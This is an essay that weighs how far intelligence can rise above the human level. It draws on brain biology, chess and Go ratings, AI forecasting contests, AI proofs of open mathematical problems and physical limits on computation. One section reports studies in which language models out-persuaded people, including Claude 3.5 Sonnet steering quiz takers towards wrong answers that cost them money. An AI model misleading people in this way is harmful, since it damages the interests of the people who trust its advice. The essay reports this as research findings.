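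Hills and Hertwig think it extremely unlikely that anyone could enhance all of a person's mental abilities at once, though they don't claim that the human mind is perfect or impossible to improve.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* replies to a stronger version of this view from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who compares mental abilities to linked sliders, where moving one up usually moves others down. The essay objects that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, while Hoel's comparison would lead us to expect the reverse.

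This reply is weaker than it looks. People with big houses also tend to have expensive cars, even though nobody can spend the same money on both, because some people have more money. Brains could differ in the same way, with all of them facing trade-offs but some having more resources overall. But then a mind with far more resources could be better at everything, and engineers can give a machine more resources. In the example above, memory and attention would both score 10 with 200 units of tissue.

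### Three reasons an improvement may not have evolved

Bostrom and Sandberg asked the same question a few years before Hills and Hertwig. They agree that people who want to improve on the brain should explain why evolution hasn't already done so, and they think there are three kinds of good answer.

One reason evolution may have left room for better minds is that conditions have changed. The brain is about 2 per cent of the body's weight but uses about 20 per cent of its energy. A brain that used even more would have been dangerous for hunter-gatherers who were often short of food, but would hardly matter to people with plenty to eat. Surgeons can also deliver babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal. Deep concentration might once have made people miss a predator, but many people now need to concentrate for hours on reading or spreadsheets.

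The second answer is that we want something different from what selection favours. Hunter-gatherers apparently had little need to count beyond five or ten, so a gift for mathematics may not have improved their chances of having children. We may value it anyway, for its usefulness or its beauty. Bostrom and Sandberg warn that if an improvement didn't evolve, it probably reduced the number of surviving offspring somehow, and that we should find out how before going ahead. For example, Bostrom and colleagues note that the mice with better memories were also more sensitive to pain.

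The third answer is that evolution couldn't have produced the improvement, or hasn't had time to. Silicon chips could have been very useful inside a brain, but living cells can't make them. Selection can also get stuck at a local optimum, as it may have done with the appendix.

All three answers apply even better to machines than to people. A data centre doesn't have to find its own food, its owners choose what to train it for, and its chips are already made of silicon. However, Bostrom and Sandberg were considering small changes to a mind that already works. They compare such changes to fitting a car with new wheels, which takes far less skill than building the car. AI developers have to build the whole system. When machines could do little, this difference made the second premise much less reassuring as a forecast. The difference matters less now that developers have built systems that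 can prove new theorems, although these systems still lack many of the brain's other abilities.

### The costs of neural tissue

In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, the science writer Douglas Fox argues that biology has little room left to improve the brain. The three obvious ways to do so are to make it larger, make its signals faster and pack its neurons more tightly, but each soon brings serious drawbacks.

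A larger brain needs more energy and much more wiring. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, which are further apart and need longer axons to connect them. A cow's brain is over 100 times as large as a mouse's, but cows don't seem any cleverer than mice. Large brains reduce the wiring they need by dividing into specialised areas with few long connections between them. If the two halves stayed equally well connected as brains got larger, the bundle of axons joining them would become thick enough to push them apart.

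Doubling an axon's width doubles the energy it uses but makes its signals only about 40 per cent faster. To carry signals twice as fast, an axon has to be about four times as wide and use four times as much energy. A brain twice as wide would need axons like these just to keep its signals from taking longer to cross it.

Smaller neurons would solve both problems, but they misfire. A neuron signals by opening tiny gates, called ion channels, which heat can also open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one opening by accident makes no difference, but in a very thin axon it can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably already misfire about six times a second, and slightly thinner ones would misfire over 100 times a second.

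Fox also reports the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth's argument that there may be little left to improve, because evolution has repeatedly arrived at the same solution. The brains of bees, octopuses, crows and mammals look very different, but the circuits they use for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit but expects each addition to the brain to bring less benefit than the last.

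These are good reasons to think that a brain made of neurons can't get much better without serious drawbacks. But a limit like this applies only to one design, and primates have already avoided one such limit because their neurons stay small as the brain grows. According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, Fox's updated version of the article, a rodent with as many neurons as a person would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while ours weighs 1.4. The rodent brain may be close to the best that its design allows, but we can infer very little from that about what a primate brain can do.

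Cooking may have removed another limit. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel points out that the other great apes, which have 20 to 40 billion neurons, may spend up to eight hours a day looking for food. She thinks our ancestors could support larger brains because they began to cook, which let them get far more energy from the same food. If she is right, technology raised the limit on brain size more than a million years ago.

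### Trade-offs that remain in a machine

Whether a trade-off would also affect a machine depends on its cause. Some trade-offs come from the body or its tissue, and others from the task itself. To tell them apart, we can imagine a mind with unlimited energy, space and memory and ask whether it would still face the trade-off.

| Trade-off | Cause | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Larger head or safer birth | Body | Disappears |
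| More neurons or less time finding food | Body | Disappears, though electricity costs money |
| Faster signals or thinner axons | Tissue | Disappears, though wires also take up space |
| Alertness or steady hands | Tissue | Disappears |
| Better memory or less pain | Tissue | Disappears |
| Smaller parts or fewer misfires | Physics | Remains, but parts can be much smaller |
| Concentrating or watching for danger | Tissue and task | Weaker, because another copy can keep watch |
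| Persisting or moving on | Task | Remains |
| Noticing detail or generalising | Task | Remains |

Misfiring is a borderline case because any small switch can misfire. Transistors also become unreliable, but at a smaller size. Fox estimates that a single stray atom can disturb a transistor at about 10 nanometres, while the limit for an axon is 150 nanometres or more. Engineers can also replace the transistor with a different kind of switch, while evolution has to keep working with neurons.

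Even a mind with unlimited memory would still have to choose between detail and generalising, because past experience never settles which details will matter next. To recognise a friend, any mind has to treat some differences between two views of a face as unimportant. It will take the friend for a stranger after a haircut if it ignores too few differences, and mistake strangers for friends if it ignores too many.

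Shereshevskii's difficulty may still have come partly from the limits of brain tissue. A computer can keep every photograph of a face in one file and a short description of its main features in another, so storing the details needn't get in the way of the description. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* suggests that a machine could also switch between styles of thinking. If a good memory interferes with creativity, a machine might be able to turn its memory down temporarily, which people can't do.

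Machines also have to decide when to persist. An AI agent fixing a program must choose between repairing its current version and starting again, and it can't find out which will work just by having more computing power. But a machine can do much better than a person even when the trade-off remains. Suppose a robot picks berries from the same bushes at the same speed but takes 0.05 seconds to reach the next bush instead of 5. It should leave each bush after about 0.4 seconds, and it collects 0.47 of a bush per second. It still loses by staying too long, since spending 2.9 seconds at each bush would cut its rate to 0.28.

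The person who leaves after 2.9 seconds would do worse by staying longer or leaving sooner, given the five seconds it takes to walk between bushes. This is what Hills and Hertwig's argument predicts. The robot still collects four and a half times as much because its designers shortened the walking time, which the person had to accept. But even if the robot moved between bushes instantly, it could never collect more than 0.6 of a bush per second, the rate at which berries come off a full one.

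## How far machines have passed people where it can be measured

In the berry example, we can calculate that no robot could collect more than 0.6 of a bush per second, so we know how far below the ceiling both the person and the robot are. For most real tasks, we know only how well the best person and the best machine have done. If the machine is far ahead, people must have been well below the ceiling, but if the two are level, both could be at the ceiling or far below it.

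These comparisons are the best test of the headroom argument's fifth premise, that the world rewards added ability.

### Games with a known ceiling

Checkers has a known ceiling, because Chinook's makers proved that the game is a draw if neither player makes a mistake. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, was already very close to it. He lost fewer than ten games in over forty years of top-level play and drew his last six against Chinook. A perfect player could improve on that record only by avoiding those few losses and beating weaker opponents more often.

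Computers have worked out perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, counting the kings, though nobody has solved the whole game. In some of these positions, the stronger side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate.

Even in a simple chess ending, a strong player can fall well short of perfect play. In 1977 the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the US champion Walter Browne to win with a king and queen against a king and rook, while a computer defended perfectly. Textbooks treated this as a fairly easy win. Perfect play would have won within 31 moves, but Browne failed to win in the 50 the rules allowed. He studied the ending for a few weeks, tried again from a similar position and succeeded on the 50th move.

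Practice probably explains why Tinsley was so much closer to perfect play than Browne. Complexity can't, because a chess ending with four pieces is far simpler than a game of checkers. Tinsley spent much of his life playing strong opponents at checkers, while Browne had only met people who defended the rook's side badly. Nobody had needed to learn how to beat a good defence, and nobody had noticed that they didn't know how.

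### Chess ratings

The ceiling for a whole game of chess is unknown, so we have to compare players with one another. Chess ratings use the Elo system, in which the gap D between two players' ratings predicts the weaker player's score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

A player rated 700 Elo points below an opponent can expect to score about 1.7 per cent of the points available in a match, because 1/(1 + 10^(700/400)) is about 1/57. Over 100 games, that might mean three or four draws and no wins.

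AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives typical ratings for several kinds of player, and these ratings are almost equally spaced.

| Weaker player | Stronger player | Gap | Weaker player's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner (800) | Average player (1500) | 700 | 1.7% |
| Average player (1500) | Professional (2200) | 700 | 1.7% |
| Professional (2200) | Magnus Carlsen at his peak (2882) | 682 | 1.9% |
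| Magnus Carlsen at his peak (2882) | Best program of July 2020 (3558) | 676 | 2.0% |

The best chess program of 2020 was rated about as far above Magnus Carlsen as Carlsen was above an ordinary professional. The comparison is approximate because programs' ratings come mostly from games against other programs.

Chess programs didn't slow down when they reached the level of the best human players. Their ratings rose from about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or 43 points a year, and then to 3558 in 2020, or 47 points a year.

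Ratings have to flatten eventually, though, because nearly perfect players mostly draw. A new program that never loses to the old champion but wins one game in ten and draws the rest scores 55 per cent, which corresponds to a lead of 35 points. If it wins only one game in a hundred, its lead is about 3.5 points. Most experts believe that perfect play leads to a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, each further improvement will add fewer points, and a program could remove most of its remaining mistakes while gaining very little rating.

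Chess handicaps are another way to estimate how far people are from perfect play. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander writes that when a computer first beat the champion in 1997, one extra pawn would have put the human ahead again. The handicap needed is now about 2.4 pawns. A perfect player would need no extra pawns, so 2.4 roughly measures how much the best human players lose through mistakes. A better program might exploit more of those mistakes and raise the figure. The AI model Claude Fable estimated that it would level off between three and five pawns, but Alexander couldn't make sense of the explanation.

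### From beginner to champion

The chess table shows three steps of about 700 points between a beginner and Carlsen, which fits poorly with a well-known claim by Yudkowsky. As Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* explains it, Yudkowsky thinks the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee is immense and the gap between the village idiot and Einstein is tiny, whereas people imagine the two gaps are about the same size. If he is right, an AI that took ten years to get from mouse to chimpanzee might reach an ordinary person's level one day and Einstein's the next.

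Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. Go programs took more than 30 years, according to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Backgammon programs took about two decades.

Progress in Go did speed up sharply at the end. In May 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player in the world, and by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. That win rate corresponds to a gain of about 360 Elo points in five months. But programs had taken most of those 30 years to get from beginner level to just below the professionals.

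Grace argues that human abilities can vary widely, from the village idiot to Einstein, even if human brains are nearly identical. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and some make the brain work less well. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it work much worse, but this doesn't tell us how hard the machine was to design or improve.

Another reply is that the human range is wide because people differ in training, and intelligence may have little to do with it. A reader made this point in a comment on *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* (Grace, 2015). A chess beginner differs from Carlsen mainly in not having studied chess. Among people with the same training, the range might be narrow, as Yudkowsky says, and an AI that learned all subjects in the same general way might cross it quickly.

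Training explains only part of the gap between chess masters and the best players. In 1983 a program called Belle became the first to earn the US title of master, which requires a rating of about 2200. Programs took another 23 years to pass the best people. Everyone between those two levels has trained for years, though some have trained harder or had better teachers than others.

The way chess programs worked may also explain the slow crossing. Grace estimates that doubling a chess program's computing power adds 30 to 60 Elo points, while doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300. At those rates, going from 800 to 2882 Elo would take 35 to 70 doublings for the program but only seven for the brain. Grace acknowledges that the brain estimate combines several weak correlations. If it is roughly right, an AI that improved with size the way people do could cross the human range much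 faster than chess programs did.

Language models have crossed the range of human ability faster. In 2020 GPT-3 usually got the answer wrong when multiplying two two-digit numbers, and six years later models were proving theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove. In forecasting, *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that the best models had passed the median member of the public by October 2025. By July 2026 several AI systems were about level with superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events. Getting from the public's level to the superforecasters' took at least nine months and probably less than two years.

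This is closer to what Yudkowsky expected, though neither record supports a crossing in a single day. It also fits the reply about training, since these models learn from general text before they practise any particular task. But the time a crossing takes also depends on how much effort people put in. Companies have spent vastly more on language models than anyone spent on chess programs in the 1970s, so a short crossing doesn't have to mean that the human range is narrow.

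### A prediction about forecasting

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that chess is a misleading example. People lose to machines at chess because people calculate too slowly, they say, and most real tasks don't require fast calculation. They think irreducible error is high in many other areas and that people are already close to it. No predictor can remove this error, because the outcome is partly random or the needed information is unavailable.

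"AI as Normal Technology", a paper published in April 2025, predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs the most direct test of the first prediction. Ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots answer the same questions, without the bots seeing the professionals' answers. Typical questions from spring 2026 were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by a certain date. Metaculus combines the forecasts within each team, usually by taking the median. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' score depends on the probability that each team gave to what actually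 happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A negative score means that the professionals did better. The scores for each season come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

| Season | Bots' average score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
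| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If the professionals gave a 70 per cent chance to something that happened, a score of −20.03 means that the bots gave it about 57 per cent, and a score of −0.26 means that they gave it 69.8 per cent. The bots were no closer to the professionals in mid-2025 than in 2024, but almost the whole gap disappeared within the next year. This was faster than Metaculus (2026) had expected in February, when it projected that AI would pass the professionals by the middle of 2027.

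The summer result is effectively a tie. Wilson reports a p-value of 0.935, so two equally good teams would nearly always finish at least this far apart by luck. The p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

In September 2026, bots took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to anyone, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the people who enter aren't necessarily the best forecasters in the world. The contest also covers only about four months, while governments and companies often need forecasts for several years ahead.

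A third comparison is more doubtful. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the accuracy of several AI systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

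Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters in the 2024 round rarely updated their predictions and worked mostly alone, although experiments have found that teams do better. AI systems may also be copying prediction markets, where people bet on events. When researchers showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, its forecasts correlated with them at 0.994. A system that copies the market can be as accurate as its traders without being able to forecast anything itself.

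The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but these are good objections to the ForecastBench result. They are weaker against the Metaculus comparison, which uses fresh human forecasts, combines them into a team forecast and hides them from the bots. Good Judgment does not accept Metaculus's professionals as a substitute for its own teams, and its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* says the AI companies haven't taken up its offer of a contest.

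The prediction about forecasting has held so far. Bots have caught up with trained people but haven't meaningfully outperformed them. However, the two would also be temporarily tied if the bots were on their way to a large lead.

### A shared ceiling or a crossing in progress

If bots and people have reached the same ceiling, the bots should stop improving at about the human level. Otherwise, they should continue past it at roughly their earlier rate. The bots gained about 19 points in the nine months before spring 2026. At that rate they would have finished the summer about seven points ahead of people, but they gained only one point and finished level. This is only weak evidence of a plateau, because luck alone can easily move a season's score by several points.

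A small lead could take a while to detect. Judging by how much scores varied from question to question in the spring, Metaculus would need about 650 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a two-point lead, and the two teams shared only 99 that season. A ten-point lead would show up almost at once.

Two teams that had the same information and used it perfectly would give the same probability for every question, so the difference between their scores would be close to zero on each question as well as on average. In the spring, the typical difference on a single question was about 18 points. According to Metaculus, the professionals did better on 64 per cent of the questions, while many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. At least one team must therefore have fallen short of the ceiling on many questions.

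The shortfall could still be small. If the professionals' probabilities had been the best possible, bots that differed from them by this much would have lost by roughly 1.7 points per question, and they actually lost by 1.25. The spring scores are therefore compatible with the professionals forecasting as well as possible and the bots doing slightly worse. They are equally compatible with both teams forecasting far less well than possible and making many of the same mistakes, because comparing the teams can't reveal errors they share.

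Systematic errors are better evidence of room above human level, because a forecaster who knew the pattern could correct them. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four platforms. The crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

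The bots also have avoidable faults. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, points out in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* that they can't read some web pages that people can and sometimes make mistakes with probability. If bots can already tie with professionals, they should move ahead when developers fix these faults, though it isn't obvious how much the fixes would help, since an unread web page matters only if it contains something that other sources don't.

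Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of prediction markets, expects any lead to be slight. In that study, markets were only about 3 per cent more accurate than simple statistical models for sport, and 6 per cent for cinema takings. Alexander replies that sports leagues try hard to keep results uncertain, with salary caps and rules that favour weak teams when they pick new players. World events are less evenly balanced. Measured by the Brier score (the squared difference between a forecast and what happened), good forecasters beat a guess of 50 per cent by about 0.04 in the sports data and by 0.13 on Metaculus.

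In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander puts the chance that AI will go well beyond the best people at forecasting at about 70 per cent. He bases his guess of how far on the size of earlier improvements, such as the gain from simple models to prediction markets, or the lead of chess programs over grandmasters. He estimates that when a prediction market gives a 50 per cent chance to something that will happen, the best possible AI would give it between 54 and 62 per cent on average. These guesses are weakly supported, since nothing connects how far machines can surpass people at chess with how far they can surpass them at predicting politics. They do show that a "superhuman" forecaster might look unimpressive on any one question and still be very useful to someone who makes thousands of decisions.

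### Persuading people against their interest

The ceiling on persuasion depends on the person being persuaded. Someone determined not to hand over any money will refuse however good the argument is, and a more intelligent persuader may not change that. This makes the second prediction plausible, but it is hard to test because experimenters can't ethically talk people into serious harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to one earlier set of tests because some of the tests only asked whether people believed a claim, and people gave up nothing by saying they did. In another, the AI tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway.

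For the 2025 paper *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people debate online with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few personal details about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 per cent of the debates that weren't ties. Without those details, it did about as well as people. GPT-4's advantage with the details was clear, but participants had nothing to lose by agreeing with a debater.

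*Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, came closer to the prediction. People earned money for correct answers in a quiz while a persuader tried to steer them towards a right or wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet persuaded them more often than humans who were paid to succeed, even when it argued for wrong answers, which cost the quiz takers money.

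Whether this counts against the prediction depends on what it means to act against your own interest. The quiz takers thought they were getting good advice, so Claude misled them about the facts but didn't persuade them to knowingly act against their own interest. Most fraud works the same way, though, so a prediction that left out deception would cover few of the cases people worry about. The prediction also concerns trained people, while the human persuaders had no special training, and an experienced salesperson might have done better than Claude.

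The prediction also concerns how well AI persuades, while much of the danger may come from how many people it can talk to. A program no better than an average swindler could hold a million conversations at once, which would give it an advantage even if people had already reached the limit of what one conversation can achieve.

### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Reeves agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that human forecasters are near the limit but thinks they chose an unusual example. In AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting*, he compares their prediction to pointing out that AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game of pure luck. He expects most fields to be more like chess, mathematics and programming, where skill matters and people are far from the ceiling.

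Mathematics is a good place to compare machines with people, because a correct proof involves no luck and leaves no irreducible error. As recently as June 2026, top mathematicians were still ahead of AI on First Proof, a careful test made up of new problems. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best AI model scored six out of ten.

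In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz writes in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

In November a mathematician at Anthropic posted a proof, made with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) notes that the proof extends to the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis.

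In December Claude settled the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while preserving sums and multiples, as a rotation or a stretch does. In a finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every such rule keeps at least one line in place, meaning that points on the line move to points on the same line. For decades mathematicians had asked whether something similar must be true in infinite-dimensional Hilbert spaces. Claude showed that it need not be, by constructing an operator that keeps no smaller part of the space in place except the point zero. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that the paper is five pages long and that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

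At least one leading specialist had argued for the opposite conclusion. Per Enflo, who found the first such operator in a different kind of space in the 1970s, posted an argument in 2023 that Hilbert spaces contain none. Researchers knew the question well and would have been proud to answer it, yet they had missed a proof short enough to read in an afternoon. As with Browne's ending, the best people were further from the best possible performance than anyone could tell until a machine did better.

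These successes exaggerate machines' lead over people, because a list of open problems contains only problems that people have failed to solve. A machine gets credit for each one it solves but loses nothing for the problems that people can solve and it can't. First Proof was a fairer comparison in this respect, and machines did worse than people on it only months earlier.

Speed, volume and quality could each explain part of the lead, but speed alone can't explain the famous results. GPT-6 Astra writes about 34 times as fast as a typist, so three days of its work equal about 100 days of continuous typing by a person. Mathematicians have spent far longer than that on the Riemann hypothesis, and probably on the invariant subspace problem too. If a few more months were all a person needed to find these proofs, someone probably would have found them.

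The number of attempts a model can make explains a lot of OpenAI's long list. A mathematician who spent one month on each of the 4,000 problems would need more than 300 years. Many of the problems had probably received little attention, and a model that tries them all will find the ones that were easier than they looked. It is less clear that the number of attempts explains the famous results, since people had already tried those problems many times. Earlier models could also have made any number of attempts without proving the Riemann hypothesis.

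The remaining factor is quality, meaning better results on each attempt, and some of it may come from breadth. No mathematician can read everything, so a model that knows the methods of every branch can combine two methods even if no one person has mastered both. The argument about working memory would lead us to expect this kind of advantage, although it could also come from what the model stored during training.

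The quality of this work need not be beyond people, however. On the same day that Anthropic's mathematician posted the proof made with Claude, others announced a separate proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis that used no AI. Claude's lead over mathematicians in late 2026 also falls far short of Bostrom's quality superintelligence, because people can follow a five-page proof once they have it, whereas a dog shown a proof would not understand it.

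The model also has a lot of room to improve. It made no reported progress on about nine in ten of the problems OpenAI gave it. A better model may solve many of those, though some may have no proof.

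## Limits that would bind any intelligence

No mind can find a proof that doesn't exist. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that in any consistent system of rules for proving facts about adding and multiplying whole numbers, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Other limits come from the energy that computing uses, the number of possibilities to search, the precision of measurements and the time that experiments take. All of these limits apply to people too, so they restrict the room above human level only where people are already close to them.

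### The best possible agent

Hutter devised AIXI, the idealised agent with the highest possible score on his and Legg's measure of universal intelligence. Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter and Legg, treat AIXI as the end point of machine intelligence.

AIXI starts with every environment that a computer program could describe and, as in that measure, halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. After each observation, it shifts weight towards the environments that predicted what it saw. It then calculates the weighted average reward of every possible plan across these environments and carries out the first step of the best one. It tries something new whenever the expected benefit of what it might learn exceeds the reward it gives up, so it needs no separate instruction to explore.

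A simpler predictor with the same weights suggests how fast such an agent could learn. Suppose a fixed program produces an endless string of zeros and ones, and the predictor guesses each digit by choosing the one predicted by the programs that hold most of the remaining weight. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of that weight. If the true program is 20 bits long, its weight stays at 2^−20, so the predictor can make at most 20 mistakes, however many digits it predicts.

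No agent can expect more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, but a specialist can beat it in a particular environment. If a safe has a random six-digit code and AIXI has no information about it, AIXI needs about 500,000 tries on average, while a burglar who already knows the code needs one.

No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Programmers can approximate it by considering only programs up to a certain length, but there are about a thousand times as many programs of 30 bits as of 20. Genewein and colleagues say that such brute-force versions need rapidly growing resources for steady gains in intelligence. AIXI is therefore such a high upper limit that we can learn little from it about how far a real machine could get. That depends on what physics allows and on whether there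 are better methods than brute force.

### Energy and the brain

Some physical limits are also too high to be useful. The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated that a one-kilogram computer could perform at most 5 × 10^50 operations a second, but at that speed its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

Landauer's principle gives a more useful limit. Resetting a bit to 0 turns two possible states of the computer into one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the disorder of the computer and its surroundings together to fall, so the surroundings must become more disordered. *Landauer’s Principle a Consequence of Bit Flows, Given Stirling’s Approximation* describes this as transferring the bit, with its energy, to the environment. The minimum energy is k × T × ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 293 kelvins, this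 comes to

1.38 × 10^−23 × 293 × 0.693 ≈ 2.8 × 10^−21 joules per bit

The brain's 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, would pay for

20 / (2.8 × 10^−21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures a second

In Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Joseph Carlsmith finds it plausible that 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second are enough to match what the brain does, and thinks 10^15 is more likely than not to be enough. An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers and keeps only the result erases at least 8 bits. Performing 10^15 such operations a second would require about a millionth of the erasures that 20 watts would allow.

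This comparison is only a rough guide, because the brain may not compute with operations like these. A computer can also, in principle, avoid most erasures by keeping enough information to run every step backwards. But neurons' energy use also suggests that the brain is far from the limit. A typical spike in the cortex takes more than ten billion times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorems, told Open Philanthropy that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to pass a single bit, and that he expects it to be very far from the theoretical limit.

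In *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*, Ma and Guo (2026) conclude the opposite, that the brain achieves 79 per cent of the efficiency that Landauer's principle allows. They simulated neurons arranged on spheres and estimated the brain's capacity from the firing patterns the model could produce. A network may be able to produce far more patterns than a brain uses, so this is weak evidence about how efficiently real brains compute.

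Jacob Cannell makes a more careful case in *Brain Efficiency*, arguing that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the practical limit for its size. He says Landauer's minimum applies only to a switch that is extremely slow or wrong half the time, and a reliable one needs roughly 50 times as much energy. Wires also use energy for every bit they carry, and the brain is mostly wiring. Cannell treats each signal arriving at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as a multiplication of 8-bit numbers. The brain does this with a flow of charged particles, and needs many thousands of them to represent a number that precisely.

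*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that none of these energy requirements follows from thermodynamics. Holding a bit reliably takes more energy, but a machine can recover most of it afterwards. Moving a bit doesn't erase it, and a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. A machine could also multiply numbers digitally, without the flow of particles.

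The table gives the energy of one multiplication as a multiple of Landauer's minimum for one bit. The figure for the brain is based on the energy of one spike divided among the roughly 5,000 synapses it is assumed to reach.

| Multiplication | Energy, in multiples of Landauer's minimum |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chip | about 250 million |
| Brain, per signal at a synapse | about 3 million to 30 million |
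| Cannell's minimum for doing it the brain's way | about 300,000 |
| Existing digital designs, if each erasure cost the minimum | about 500 |
| Digital multiplication in principle | less than 16 |

By these figures, the brain uses 10 to 100 times as much energy as Cannell's minimum and at least 180,000 times as much as the thermodynamic minimum. So Cannell may be roughly right about machines that work the way brains do, but his critic is right about the laws of physics. In the discussion below the reply, Cannell agrees that his claim covers only conventional computers, which erase information as they run, and that he should say so more often.

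Engineers may never get close to the thermodynamic minimum. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* treats about 60 times Landauer's minimum per bit as an ambitious but realistic goal for future chips, close to Cannell's allowance for reliability. With that allowance, existing digital designs would need about 30,000 times the minimum per multiplication. This estimate is still only a tenth of Cannell's figure, but it leaves out the wires.

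Cannell also argues that the brain is slow because a faster one would use too much power and produce too much heat. An artificial brain of the same design, running a million times as fast, would use about 10 megawatts. In a space the size of a skull, it would become hotter than the surface of the sun. But a machine doesn't have to fit into a skull or run on 20 watts. A data centre that was only as energy-efficient as the brain could do five million times as much computing on 100 megawatts. Cannell's argument is therefore a reason to doubt his main target, the idea that an AI could suddenly become vastly more capable on the hardware it already has, but not a reason to think that people are near the limit of intelligence.

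### Searches that outgrow any computer

For some problems, the work needed grows so fast with the problem's size that even a huge increase in computing power makes little difference. Suppose a foundation has to decide which of n projects to fund and tests every combination. Each project is a yes-or-no choice, so there are 2^n combinations, and every extra project doubles the work. Since 2^10 is 1,024, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only about ten more projects in the same time.

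A computer that tests a billion combinations a second can test every combination of 46 projects in a day. A computer a million times as fast could do this for 66 projects. Even a machine that worked at Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, and erased just one bit for each combination could handle only 97 projects in a year on 20 watts.

These figures apply to brute force, and a good planner would look for structure first. If the 60 projects are split evenly among six departments with separate budgets and no effect on one another, the planner can solve each department on its own. That takes 6,144 tests (6 × 1,024) instead of about 10^18. A planner can also settle for a very good combination instead of the best one. Genewein and colleagues point out that programs play chess far better than people, although no machine will ever search the whole game. Limits of this kind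 usually apply to finding exact answers in the hardest possible cases, while people mostly need good answers in cases that have some structure.

The limit does bind when a problem has no structure to use and a nearly right answer is worthless. Finding a secret key of 128 random bits can be such a problem, because a key with one wrong bit opens nothing. If guessing is the only way in, the machine at Landauer's limit would need over a billion years to try every key. For most problems, though, nobody knows in advance how good an approximation can be. Genewein and colleagues say that often the only way to find out is to look for one and run it, so theory helps little in predicting what a superintelligence could do.

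Some of these limits are conjectures that could be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerns the problem of setting each of n variables to true or false so that a list of short conditions is satisfied. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case work grows exponentially with n, whatever the method. Genewein and colleagues report that AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI produced candidate refutations in 2026. If the work grew as 2^√n, for example, a computer that could handle about 2,100 variables in a day could handle about 3,200 if it were a thousand times as fast. With growth of 2^n, the same speedup would add only about ten variables.

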